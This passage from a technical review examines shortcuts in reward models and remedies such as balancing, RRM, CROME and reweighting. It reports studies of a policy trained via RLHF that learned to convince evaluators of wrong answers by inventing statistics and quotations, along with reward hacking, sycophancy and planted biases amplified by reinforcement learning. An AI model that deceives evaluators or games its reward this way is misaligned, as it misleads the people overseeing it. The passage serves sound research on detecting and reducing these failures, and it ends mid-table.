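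*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) directly compares deleting inputs with discouraging their use. A robot arm hands over a coffee mug while following an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". The reward model receives 19 numbers that describe the scene, and a language model lists which of them matter for the instruction. One version sets the other numbers to zero, while another keeps them but penalises the reward model if its score changes when they change. With a correct list, both versions did better than a reward model that read the instruction but had no list. With the language model's imperfect list, deletion did poorly, especially as the number of demonstrations grew, while the penalty still helped.

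On a real robot arm, the version with the penalty chose better movements from a fixed set of recordings. Compared with the model that only read the instruction, its average shortfall from the best available movement was 59.4 percent lower with the correct list and 44.8 percent lower with the language model's list. No policy was trained on these rewards, so it is unclear how well they would work under optimisation. Still, a penalty seems safer than deleting inputs when a builder is unsure which ones matter.

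Larger robot reward models trained on video are closer to language reward models. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned vision-language models, which read both images and text, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Given a task instruction and a video of a robot, each model scores progress from 1 to 5. Most available videos showed successes, so Lee and colleagues created failures by changing a video's instruction or cutting the video short. Training the smaller model without these artificial failures raised its average error on their benchmark from 0.845 to 1.450 points. The error barely changed (0.806 against 0.797) on the part of the benchmark drawn from a dataset with real failures.

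Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to the limited range of failures in the real data. A source shortcut like the one in the hospital X-rays could also have contributed. Before they added the artificial failures, every video from the larger collection had the top score, so a model could do well in training by recognising the collection and ignoring the instruction.

Their results on held-out accuracy are more encouraging than those of Tien and colleagues. Across three simulated tasks, reward models with lower error on held-out runs led to better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. On a real robot, reinforcement learning with the larger model's scores raised the success rate from 5 to 50 percent for moving a toy monkey and from 10 to 80 percent for opening a drawer. With human scores, the success rates were 75 and 90 percent. Each rate comes from only 20 trials.

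The two sets of results may be compatible. Lee and colleagues compared reward models at different stages of training, including one with no training on the task, so the models' accuracy varied widely. Tien and colleagues mostly compared models that were already very accurate, and found that the remaining differences in accuracy predicted little. Lee and colleagues also started from a policy that had learned from demonstrations, which probably made strange behaviour like the spinning arm harder for the policy to learn.

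Visual shortcuts remain a concern. According to *Beyond Pixels* (2026), reward models trained on large collections of robot demonstrations still misjudge scenes that look different but have the same meaning. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar weakness in large robot policies.

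### How far the results carry over to language models

The most obvious difference is that text has no separate input for each feature. A builder can withhold a whole issue description but can't remove its difficulty while keeping its meaning. De Haan and colleagues tested a mild version of this problem by mixing the hill-climbing car's inputs, so that each input contained a little of every quantity. The reward from their search for the right inputs then fell from −137 to −145 when they used total reward and from −140 to −165 when they asked the expert. For language reward models, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) proposes learning to separate useful factors from spurious ones inside the network, since nobody can list them in advance.

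The networks also differ in pretraining. Tien and colleagues' small networks had none, so they had to learn the whole task from preferences, including what food and mouths are. A language model already trained on code should rely less on shortcuts, but pretraining is only partial protection, judging by how much the RoboReward model depended on artificial failures. The effect sizes in Reacher, including the almost proportional harm from extra inputs, are therefore a poor guide to the effect sizes in a language reward model.

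The warning that test accuracy can mislead carries over better, because held-out runs lack the behaviour that appears only when a policy is optimised against the reward model, whatever the size of the network. Tien and colleagues' reward models also failed even though they learned from pairwise comparisons, which protect against guessing task difficulty.

Their experiments provide less evidence about withholding task context in particular. Of the eight unnecessary inputs in Reacher, only the target's coordinates describe the task. Joint speed, which the policy exploited, describes the arm's behaviour, and its counterpart in code would be the length of a patch. The irrelevant blocks are more like the difficulty of an issue, and the remedy there left the input in place. For a scorer that judges whether a patch resolves an issue, hiding the issue text is more like hiding the food from the Feeding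 model, because the true reward depends on the hidden information.

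## When withholding context makes the reward model worse

Hiding the food from the Feeding robot's reward model did harm because the true reward depended on the food. In many language tasks, the true reward similarly depends on the request. *RMGAP* includes a terse, formal, two-sentence definition of armed robbery that is a good answer for someone drafting legal documents but a poor one for someone preparing a safety workshop for teenagers. The definition doesn't indicate who asked, so it can't be scored reliably without the request.

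### What a scorer learns when it has to guess

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, describe the guess as an average over the contexts that the scorer can't see:

$$u(x,y) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\, u\big((x,z),y\big).$$

Here $x$ is the scorer's input, $z$ is the missing context and $u$ is the value of output $y$. Suppose the lawyer and the workshop leader are equally likely. The short definition is worth 1 to the lawyer and 0 to the workshop leader, and a long, chatty explanation is worth the reverse. Both outputs then average 0.5. If the scorer adds a tiny bonus for length, it picks the long explanation every time and is right half the time.

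Training without the request makes a bonus for length likely. If the longer answer wins 60 percent of the training pairs, a scorer that reads the request could in principle still predict every label and bring its loss close to zero. A scorer without the request, and with no other clue in the outputs, can do no better than give the longer answer a 60 percent chance in every pair, which lowers its loss only from 0.693 to 0.673. Withholding the request therefore rules out shortcuts that depend on its wording, but it also removes information the scorer could have used instead of output-only shortcuts.

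Pitis and colleagues measured how much withholding context hurts a reward model, using pairs of answers whose ranking depends entirely on the context. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the prompts, the answers and two contexts for each prompt, one favouring each answer. In one example, the task is to write an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. An essay about nutrition and history is better for a student in a nutrition class, while one about sales is better for a student entering a business competition.

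Without the context, all the models scored about 50 percent, as the design guarantees. Models that had not trained on this kind of data scored between 68 and 93 percent when a short sentence stated the criterion, and between 63 and 81 percent when the context described the user's situation instead. A reward model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on such pairs, scored 98.5 and 96.2 percent, respectively. In a small check, people agreed with the labels about as often.

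The same models gained little from context on Preference Bench, a dataset where the better answer is usually clear without it. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy rose from 85.4 to 86.0 percent with context. Withholding context also does less harm when the output repeats the task, as the solutions often did in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*.

### A dispute over misleading answers

Those figures measure accuracy on fixed pairs. A dispute over a well-known paper gives some idea of what happens when a policy trains against a reward model that lacks the context. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) claimed that ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can teach a language model to convince people of wrong answers, without anyone intending it.

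Wen and colleagues took their main task from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset with passages of about 5,000 tokens. The policy, based on Llama 2 7B, chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. They trained it against two reward models in separate experiments. The task-specific reward model learned from human judgments of such arguments. The general reward model learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' replies.

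Wen and colleagues then hired 35 evaluators, who had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The evaluators approved 6.0 percentage points more of the policy's answers after it was trained with the task-specific reward model, and 9.4 points more after it was trained with the general one, but the accuracy of the answers barely changed. On questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent with the task-specific reward model and from 46.7 to 70.2 percent with the general one. The trained policy had become better at inventing evidence, including statistics and quotations.

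As a control, they trained a policy directly on whether its answers were correct. Its accuracy improved, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that flaws in the learned rewards were responsible, but it doesn't show which ones.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to extend this work but ended up re-examining it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published in the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR. Using the original code and the general reward model, they reproduced the basic pattern, in which the learned reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained policies each gave a single letter, A or B, about 98 percent of the time. The published starting model already chose B in 88.5 percent of cases.

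One possible explanation comes from the code. Neither reward model received the passage during reinforcement learning. Each scored an input containing only a question, two possible answers and an argument, so neither could check the argument against the passage. The task-specific reward model had also been trained without the passage, so it could learn only from patterns in the question, answers and argument. The general reward model had been trained on ordinary chat and lacked necessary context only during reinforcement learning.

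The policy also lacked information, because the code cut its input to fewer than 500 tokens, roughly a tenth of a typical passage. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough to settle the question, and it classified 88.6 percent of those in the training set as insufficient. A policy that has too little information to learn to answer correctly can still learn to write answers that sound correct.

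Their fix gave the full passage to both the reward model and the policy. It also replaced Llama 2 7B with Llama 3.1 8B, which can read longer texts, and changed the prompts so that the policy reasoned before it answered. Another run kept the new model and prompts but removed the passage. Guessing gives 50 percent accuracy.

| Set-up | Passage for the reward model | Passage for the policy | Accuracy before and after training |
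|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | Opening only | About 52%, then about 50% |
| New model and prompts | None | Opening only | Little better than chance after training |
| New model and prompts, passage restored | Full | Full | 49%, then 72% |

The last two rows differ only in access to the passage, and accuracy is about 20 points higher with it. Not all of that gain can be credited to the reward model, because the policy regained the passage at the same time, and a policy that can't read the passage will fail however good its reward is. The results don't include a run that gives the full passage to the policy and none of it to the reward model, which would separate the two effects.

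The first two rows show the effect of the other fixes. Chandna and colleagues count a run as reward hacking if the learned reward rises while accuracy falls. By that definition, the new model and prompts removed the hacking even though the passage was still withheld, which conflicts with their summary that the missing text caused all of it. But accuracy had originally fallen by only about two points, so the disappearance of that fall matters little. The new prompts also marked which of the policy's quotations matched the passage word for word. If the middle run kept those marks, its reward model still had some information about the text.

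Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the task-specific reward model or repeat the human study. Their criticism is harder to apply to the paper's second task, programming, where approval of wrong programs also rose. The reward there came from running each problem's two easiest tests, so no reward model was missing context. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues would be "somewhat surprised" if such faults explained most of that result.

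Wen and colleagues replied in the forum version of the re-examination that they had withheld the passage deliberately, to simulate real supervision, in which people don't have time to check a long article. They also said that many developers shorten inputs to save computation, and that they themselves had never prompted, trained or explicitly rewarded the policy to deceive. They stand by the word "unintended" but accept that people can disagree about what counts as unintended.

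The argument from realism has some merit, since people do approve things they haven't checked. But the evaluators in the study had the passage in front of them, so the reward model had less information than the people it stood in for. Chandna and colleagues point out that judges in the earlier debate experiments, which Wen and colleagues cite as precedent, had a tool for verifying quotations. They also complain that Wen and colleagues never mention the missing passage, but an appendix table does list the reward model's inputs without one. The same table leaves the passage out of the policy's inputs, although the policy received part of it, so readers could easily have taken its absence from the reward model's inputs for shorthand.

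The human results still stand. People accepted more wrong answers from a policy whose reward model could not check them. These results are weak evidence about standard RLHF, because a careful developer would not hide the passage from the reward model on purpose. They are more useful as a warning about restricting the reward model's input, because someone who withheld the passage to prevent a context-only shortcut would create the same conditions.

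### Reward models often neglect the context they have

Restoring the context helps only if the reward model uses it, and *RMGAP* tests whether reward models do so when the context is a request for a particular style. Its 1,097 instances cover chat, writing, reasoning and safety. Each instance has four answers that differ in features such as formality, length and technicality. Each answer has a matching request in three wordings, for a total of 4,388 answers and 13,164 requests.

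A scorer that ignored the request would get 50 percent on pairs and 25 percent when picking the best of four answers. Among the 24 reward models tested, the highest scores were 69.97 percent on pairs and 49.27 percent on best of four. These are only 40 percent and about a third of the way, respectively, from the baseline to a perfect score. One older reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, scored 50.01 and 25.15 percent, no better than a scorer that ignored the request.

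Size helped less than one might expect. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion parameters, had the highest pairwise score, just ahead of a 235-billion-parameter general language model that ranked all four answers at once. The smaller model also gave the same ranking for all three wordings of a request 58 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for the larger one. But consistency means little by itself, because a scorer that ignored the request would be perfectly consistent.

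Some of the errors may come from the benchmark rather than the reward models. Language models wrote and vetted the requests, and people inspected only a fifth of the instances. The reasoning answers are all correct and differ only in style, so there is little to distinguish them, and scores were lower on reasoning than on chat. *RMGAP* does not train policies, so it can't show how much these errors matter when a policy is optimised against a reward model.

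Pitis and colleagues found more basic failures to follow context. They added an instruction to Preference Bench saying that bad answers should receive the higher ratings, so a model that followed it would reverse its preferences. Llama 3 8B Instruct still agreed with the original preferences 86.5 percent of the time. GPT-4 Turbo did much better but still agreed with them 30.9 percent of the time.

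Language models are worse judges of answers about long texts. Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *LongRM*, tested four models on pairs of answers about texts of up to 128,000 tokens. Most did well when the text was under 1,000 tokens, but all four scored below 50 percent at 4,000 tokens, and none recovered reliably at greater lengths. Some of the drop came from models failing to produce a usable verdict. One model scored zero on a set of two-way choices, which would be very unlikely if it were guessing.

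Tang and colleagues had a strong model judge answers using only the relevant parts of a text, then put the irrelevant parts back and trained the judge to reach the same verdict from the full text. With a second stage that aligned its verdicts with its explanations, Qwen3 8B's average score on their benchmark rose from 31.3 to 43.9 percent. Guessing would give 37.5 percent, so it is still not a reliable judge. The 4,000-token limit doesn't always hold, since the repaired QuALITY experiment got useful rewards from longer passages.

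### Needed context and merely predictive context

A builder deciding what to withhold can put these questions to each piece of context:

1. If the output stayed the same and this context changed, could the right verdict change? If so, the reward model needs it. Another passage can make the same argument false, whereas a new project name can't by itself break a patch.
2. Did the people who supplied the labels rely on it? A reward model without it has to predict their verdicts from less than they knew, and will fill the gap with whatever correlates.
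3. Does the output already contain it? Removing it then costs little accuracy, but it also does little to prevent a shortcut.
4. Will outputs for different tasks compete? If so, even context that only predicts difficulty may be worth keeping. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted each prompt's estimated average score, the share of selected responses that passed automatic instruction checks fell by 6 to 11 percentage points, depending on the reward model.
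5. Does the reward model use it when it is there? Pairs whose order reverses with the context are the best test, at the lengths the model will meet in use.

The first question settles most cases. It informally restates the earlier condition that the context should add nothing once the output is known. The answer depends on what the reward model is judging, so the same text can be essential for one score and a distraction for another.

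| Judgement | Context needed to judge | Context that only predicts the label |
|---|---|---|
| Is this answer about a passage right? | The passage and the question | How hard the question sounds |
| Does this explanation suit the reader? | Who is asking, and why | Which dataset the request came from |
| Does this patch resolve the issue? | The reported behaviour and the surrounding code | The project's name and its issue template |
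| Is this patch readable? | Project conventions, where they are unusual | The issue's difficulty |

Deciding what to withhold is harder when the same text contains both information needed to judge a response and cues that could create spurious correlations, as an issue description does. A builder can remove the template and the project's name, but can't remove the hint about difficulty without also removing the requirement.

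## Keeping the context and breaking the correlation

If the difficulty hint has to stay in the issue text, the builder can still change or reweight the training data until the hint no longer predicts the label.

### Balancing the outputs within each task

The most direct remedy is to collect several outputs for every task and make sure half of them pass. A scorer that uses only the task then can't get its cross-entropy below 0.693, just as with same-task pairs, but the builder keeps the pass/fail labels.

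Agents rarely produce equal numbers of passing and failing outputs, so the builder can weight the outputs to balance them. On a task with pass rate $p_x$, each passing output gets a weight of $1/(2p_x)$ and each failing one a weight of $1/(2(1-p_x))$. With nine passes and one failure, the weights are 0.56 and 5, so each group's weights add up to 5. The ten outputs carry about as much information as $4p_x(1-p_x) \times 10 = 3.6$ equally weighted ones. If the one failure is mislabelled, perhaps because of an over-specific test, half of the task's total weight is on a wrong label.

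Weights don't help when all of a task's outputs have the same label. In the 90/10 example, this happens to 35 percent of tasks if the builder samples ten outputs for each, and it takes 29 outputs per task to bring the share below 5 percent. The builder can get the missing label from a different agent, using a weaker one for easy issues and a stronger one for hard issues. But if the weak agent contributes only failures, its style predicts failure, and the builder has replaced a context-only shortcut with an output-only one. Each agent should therefore contribute both passes and failures.

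Balancing also changes what the score means. A scorer trained this way gives 50 percent to a patch it can't judge, although the real chance of passing may be 90 percent on an easy issue. A builder who needs real probabilities can estimate the issue's pass rate $p_x$ separately and add $\log\frac{p_x}{1-p_x}$ (2.2 for a rate of 90 percent) to the score before the sigmoid. This term accounts for the issue's difficulty, and the builder can leave it out when comparing patches for the same issue.

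The experimental support is weaker than the arithmetic. The nearest evidence, which does not involve pass/fail labels, comes from Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026). *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* trained a small network to work out a prompt from a response, then tested whether the network matched the prompt more closely to a good response than to a longer or more flattering rewrite of that response. With 20,000 prompts and one response each, it succeeded 79.3 percent of the time. Using 80,000 prompts raised this to 83.3 percent, while using four responses to each of the original 20,000 raised it to 87.7 percent. For the same number of responses, adding responses per prompt therefore helped more than adding prompts, except on mathematics, where the larger set of prompts did better (98 against 93 percent).

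### Adding pairs that the shortcut gets wrong

Balancing stops a reward model from using the task as a substitute for judging the output. Most published methods mainly target the opposite problem, the output-only shortcut, in which the model ignores the prompt when it judges the response. They start from same-prompt pairs, in which difficulty already cancels, and push the model to use the context, whereas input restriction removes it.

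Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, short for robust reward model, do this by mixing in responses to other prompts. They shuffle the dataset twice, so that each prompt lines up with two other examples and has six candidate responses, two of its own and four written for something else. The six responses form 15 pairs:

- The original pair keeps its label.
- In eight pairs, one of the prompt's own responses meets a foreign one. The prompt's own response wins, even if people rejected it in the original comparison.
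- In six pairs, both responses are foreign, and the label is a tie.

In the original data, about 60 percent of the preferred responses were longer than the rejected ones. After the mixing, a long response placed under the wrong prompt is labelled worse than an on-topic one, so length predicts the label less well. The method's main attraction is that it does the same for bold type, stock opening phrases and artefacts that nobody has thought of.

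The mixing creates 14 new pairs for every original one, and most are too easy to teach the model anything. Liu and colleagues therefore trained an ordinary reward model first, ran it on half of the new pairs, and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. The training set still grew from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million.

They tested the result on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. With Gemma 2 9B as the base model, average accuracy rose from 80.61 to 84.15 percent. Accuracy on the hardest chat questions rose from 51.54 to 65.57 percent, but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.58 to 90.62 percent.

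The gains were larger when the reward model chose among responses. On AlpacaEval 2, a judge compares a system's answers with GPT-4's, and the length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. This win rate was 40.52 percent when the standard reward model picked the best of 64 responses and 62.82 percent when RRM did, and the responses RRM picked were about 40 percent shorter.

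Much of this may be due to length. Liu and colleagues also trained policies by direct preference optimisation on labels from each reward model. The length-controlled win rate was 33.46 percent with the standard model and 52.49 percent with RRM. ODIN, an earlier method that removes only the effect of length, reached 48.29 percent, nearly four fifths of RRM's gain over the standard model. Leaving out the ties lowered RRM's win rate only slightly, to 51.73 percent.

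Preferring a response written for the prompt over one written for a different prompt suits chat better than code. A failing patch for the right issue is no more correct than a patch for a different issue, and a reward model can usually distinguish the two by file names alone. Such pairs teach it to recognise relevance, but the harder problem in scoring code is rejecting a relevant patch that gets one condition wrong.

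Srivastava and colleagues get closer to that problem with CROME, the training method in the paper whose causal model came up earlier. A language model first lists the qualities that matter for a given question, such as factual accuracy, which serve as a rubric. It then rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse while changing as little else as possible. The better version wins the resulting pair. CROME also places two answers under an unrelated question and labels them a tie. With $\Delta$ for the difference between their scores, the loss on a tie is

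$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\right],$$

which is lowest when the scores are equal. As in RRM, a filter keeps the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.

Here, though, every version with some kind of tie did better than the version with edits alone. This is probably because edits that make an answer clearer often make it longer too, which gives the reward model a new length shortcut that the ties counteract.

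Srivastava and colleagues trained several base models on one chat dataset, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the editor. When Gemma 2 9B took both answers as input together, RewardBench accuracy was 81.22 percent for standard training, 82.54 for RRM and 87.84 for CROME. With a Bradley-Terry reward model, CROME's lead over RRM was smaller, at 85.46 percent against 83.46, and CROME did worse on the hardest chat questions. A weaker editor, Gemma 3 27B, still gave 85.15 percent in the two-answer format, so the benefit doesn't depend entirely on copying a stronger model's judgement.

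CROME also did better than RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of rewording and other changes that preserve meaning. But such changes still reduced its accuracy by about a fifth (19.78 percent, against 21.54 percent for RRM), so it remains quite sensitive to surface features of the text.

The edits depend on a language model correctly identifying what makes an answer good. For code, tests could partly replace the model's judgement. Someone building a dataset could remove one required condition from a passing patch, run the tests, and keep the edited patch as a failing example if the tests fail. The two patches would share an issue, an author and nearly all their text, leaving very few shortcuts for a reward model to learn.

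### Giving some pairs more weight

New pairs are expensive, but the original data usually contain some examples that contradict the shortcut. Two methods find these examples and train on them more.

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, begin with an ablation in which they took response pairs from the training data of a strong open reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, and replaced each prompt with random others. The gap between the two responses' scores stayed centred on its original value. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that a wrong prompt lowers a response's score a good deal, but the two results are compatible because the wrong prompt may lower both scores by the same amount.

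Mao and colleagues split the gap into a prompt-free part $c$, which depends only on the two responses, and a prompt-related remainder. With $\Delta r(x')$ for the gap under prompt $x'$, they define $c$ as the number that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[\sigma\big(\Delta r(x') - c\big)\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Subtracting $c$ leaves the model with no preference between the two responses, on average over prompts. The left side of the equation falls steadily as $c$ rises, so a binary search finds $c$. Suppose scores run from −4 to 4, and the gap is 3 under the pair's own prompt and 1 under another, with the two prompts weighted equally. The search starts with the interval from −8 to 8.

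1. At the midpoint, 0, the average is 0.84. That is above one half, so $c$ lies between 0 and 8.
2. At 4 the average is 0.16, so $c$ lies between 0 and 4.
3. At 2 the average is exactly one half, so $c = 2$.

The prompt-free part is 2 and the prompt-related part, under the pair's own prompt, is 1.

A plain average of the gaps would also give 2 here, but a few extreme gaps can badly distort it. Mao and colleagues describe a response that leads by a million points on 0.1 percent of prompts and trails by one point on all the others. The average gap is about +999 even though the response nearly always loses, whereas solving the equation gives about −1.

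Ideally, each prompt's weight would reflect how likely it was to produce those two responses. For most datasets nobody knows these likelihoods, so the method gives the pair's own prompt a fixed weight and divides the rest among random prompts. If the pair's own prompt gets all the weight, the method counts the whole gap as prompt-free.

During training, the method computes $c$ for each pair as preferred minus rejected and updates the model only on pairs where $c$ is below a moving threshold. The other pairs go back into the dataset and can be retried a limited number of times. If the model has started to favour length, $c$ is low for pairs in which the shorter response was preferred, and these are the examples that can correct the bias. The method doesn't need a second model, but the reward model has to score every pair under several prompts.

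Mao and colleagues tested this with a 1-billion-parameter model on two deliberately spoiled datasets. In one, the longer response won 80 percent of the pairs. RewardBench accuracy was 50.6 percent with ordinary training and 55.8 percent with their method. For the other, they copied half the examples and added to each copied prompt a request for the longest or shortest possible answer, whichever made the originally rejected response win. An ideal model would learn to follow the request and keep its other preferences. The model with ordinary training reached 46.4 percent, below chance, and learned to score the responses people had originally rejected higher. With the new method it reached 51.6 percent, almost the same as with training on the clean data alone (52.0 percent). A model this small barely beats guessing even on clean data, so these tests are better evidence for the mechanism than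 for the size of the benefit.

When Llama 3 8B was trained on 300,000 ordinary preference pairs, average RewardBench accuracy was 0.72 for the plain model, 0.77 for RRM and 0.82 for Mao and colleagues' method. With Mistral 7B, the figures were 0.66, 0.70 and 0.75, in the same order. When reward models trained on another dataset picked the best of 32 responses, the length-controlled win rates were 35.8, 41.1 and 44.7 percent.

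A weakness of this definition is that if the model rewards length only after a feature request, the method leaves that bonus in place, because it changes with the prompt and so counts as prompt-related.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, find the useful examples with a second model that isn't given part of the context. They studied reward models that judge answers to questions about images. When trained on one of three datasets, these models averaged 91.4 percent accuracy on new examples from that dataset and 68.1 percent on the other two. Models that were never given the images scored only 1.2 points lower on new examples from their training dataset.

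One of the datasets shows where the shortcut came from. Its makers produced bad answers by inserting false details into good ones, and these details often described things the question hadn't asked about. A model could learn that irrelevant description means a bad answer and never check the picture. Length was only a small part of the problem, because the text-only models stayed accurate on test sets in which good and bad answers were equally long.

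The remedy trains the two models side by side, one with images and one without. Each example's weight in the full model's loss is

$$w = \frac{L_{\text{text}}}{L_{\text{full}} + L_{\text{text}}},$$

where $L_{\text{text}}$ and $L_{\text{full}}$ are the two models' losses on it. If the text-only model finds an example easy, with a loss of 0.1 against 0.3 for the full model, the weight is 0.25. If it gets the example badly wrong, with a loss of 1.5, the weight is 0.83. The builder discards the text-only model after training.

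Average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from 68.1 to 78.5 percent, while accuracy on familiar data fell from 91.4 to 90.2 percent, as expected when a model stops relying on a shortcut. Reweighting also improved selection among 64 answers. On one benchmark, the reweighted model's choices scored 44.5, while a standard reward model's choices scored 39.9, below the 43.4 that the answering model scored without selection.

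This is the easiest method to adapt to context-only shortcuts, because the builder chooses the second model's input. Li and colleagues suggest that the framework could address other kinds of shortcut. For a code scorer with pass/fail labels, the second model would receive only the issue. In the 90/10 example, its loss is 0.105 on outputs that fit the task's usual result and 2.303 on the exceptions. While the full model is still at chance, with a loss of 0.693, the weights are 0.13 and 0.77, which raises the exceptions' share of the total weight from 10 to 39 percent. Within-task balancing would raise it to 50 percent, but it requires every task's pass rate. The second model estimates difficulty from the text, so this method works even with one output per task.

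### Rewarding answers that reveal the request

A patch that reveals the issue is a leak when the builder has withheld the issue, but Lu and colleagues treat the same property as a sign of quality. They reason that a response that follows the prompt should contain enough information to reconstruct the prompt.

They pass each response through a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a language model's internal state as a long list of features with only a few active. The small network described earlier then predicts the language model's internal representation of the prompt from those features. The squared error $s$ measures how badly the response matches the request. Training the reward model uses the loss

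$$-\log\sigma\big(r_w - r_l + k(s_w - s_l)\big),$$

where $w$ marks the preferred response, $l$ the rejected one, and $k$ sets the strength. If the preferred response has the lower error, the extra term is negative and the loss is larger, so training pushes the two scores further apart. The finished model scores a response roughly as a standard one would, minus $k$ times the error.

With Gemma 2 9B, RewardBench accuracy rose from 83.22 to 86.83 percent, compared with 85.93 percent for RRM. With the 2-billion-parameter version, RRM was more accurate, at 75.51 percent compared with 74.54. When the 9B models picked the best of eight responses, the length-controlled win rate rose only from 48.31 to 49.94 percent.

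Two tests with rewritten responses are more informative about shortcuts. In the first, the standard model preferred a lengthened response to a shortened one with the same content only 24.6 percent of the time, so it had a bias towards brevity. The new model did so 48.0 percent of the time, close to the ideal of 50. The second test paired a long response that stayed on topic with one that drifted. The standard model chose correctly half the time and the new model 64.2 percent of the time.

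Accuracy on safety questions fell from 83.24 to 79.05 percent for the smaller model and from 89.73 to 88.24 percent for the larger. A good refusal reveals much less about a harmful request than a dangerous answer does. The drop would presumably be larger if Lu and colleagues did not already switch off the extra term for about the worst 7 percent of training pairs.

A deeper limit is that the error by itself picked the preferred response only 48.7 percent of the time. Lu and colleagues see this as evidence that the error adds information independent of the human labels. But it also means that the error can't be used to tell a right answer from a wrong one on the same topic, and they acknowledge that it may favour wrong but on-topic answers. A policy being optimised could presumably lower the error just by restating the request.

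*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* also works inside the network. It splits the internal representation into two parts and computes the score from only one. A small extra network, the adversary, is trained to predict the preference from the other part, and training removes from that part whatever the adversary can use. The paper reports less sensitivity to length and flattery, but the objective doesn't obviously guarantee this. If length predicts the label, training removes it from the part that the score ignores, but nothing in the loss keeps it out of the part that the score uses.

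RewardBench scores give only a rough ranking of these methods. For base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, RRM's gain over standard training ranged from 1.3 to 5.5 points across the four papers that measured it, depending on the data and the form of the reward model. Each later paper also tuned its own method and used RRM as a baseline.

### Biases that survive

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five open reward models, four of them recent and near the top of the RewardBench 2 ranking. To test for length bias, it compared a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem with a concise correct answer and with a wordy correct one. The old model favoured wordy answers. Several recent models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. Their developers had curated the data to remove the preference for wordiness,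 and evidently overcorrected. Lu and colleagues' standard model also favoured brevity.

Other biases were just as persistent. Opening a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percent. The reward models' scores also correlated with how closely a response matched the style of particular language models. These correlations averaged only about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. This is a reason to have every agent contribute both good and bad outputs.

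The repair that Fein and colleagues propose needs no retraining. They collect responses with and without a feature, such as hedged and direct versions of the same answer, and average the reward model's final hidden state over each group. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction $p$ that stands for the feature. Before the last layer computes the score, they remove that direction from the hidden state $h$:

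$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p.$$

When the models chose among 64 responses to a prompt, removing the length direction cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.10 to 0.04. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. Fein and colleagues consider this no meaningful loss, though their test allowed for a drop of up to 5 points. For the chat prompts, they had to build the direction from new chat examples instead of reusing the one from mathematics.

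The repair failed on sycophancy. Fein and colleagues kept only questions that a reward model answered correctly on its own, then added a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt. The five models preferred the user's wrong answer in 24 to 63 percent of cases. No adjustment along a single direction reduced this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing some other harm. Sycophancy is an interaction shortcut, so the bonus an answer receives depends on the prompt, and removing one fixed direction can't correct for that.

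A harder case arises when the shortcut and real quality occur together in nearly every example. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a language model so that, when a prompt contained the phrase "can you", its better answers tended to mention "AI" and its worse ones did not. They built preference data from this model's outputs, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. In 41.21 percent of pairs, the preferred answer contained the keyword and the rejected one didn't. The reverse held in 0.12 percent. When the content was otherwise similar, the judge chose the version without the keyword 79.4 percent of the time, so it did not favour the word itself.

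The reward model trained on these pairs preferred the version with the keyword in 76.9 percent of matched comparisons. Reinforcement learning with this model raised the share of answers containing the keyword from 19 to 100 percent. Nine other planted biases, including brand promotion and sexism, also became more common under best-of-N selection, but more slowly.

Hahm and colleagues report that specialised reward models don't solve the problem without lowering the quality of the answers. They cite RRM; WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models; and InfoRM, which compresses the internal representation to keep only what predicts preferences. InfoRM has difficulty because the keyword does predict preferences here. RRM's extra pairs put the keyword on the losing side often enough, but a model can rank those pairs correctly by relevance and still use the keyword to rank the original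 pairs.

Even a perfect reward model might have amplified the keyword. Outside reward models with no preference for the keyword still selected answers containing it more often as N grew, because those answers were better. The amplification disappeared only when answers with and without the keyword were equally good. The experiment deliberately planted an unusually strong correlation, but it shows that the training data must include good outputs without the suspect feature and bad outputs with it. If the agent being trained never produces such outputs, the builder has to get them from another agent or by editing existing ones.

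In the table, results are RewardBench accuracy before and after unless the entry gives another measure.

| Method | Shortcut treated | Main cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-task balancing | Context-only | Many outputs per task, up to 29 in the 90/10 example | Lowest task-only loss rises from 0.325 to 0.693 (calculated) |
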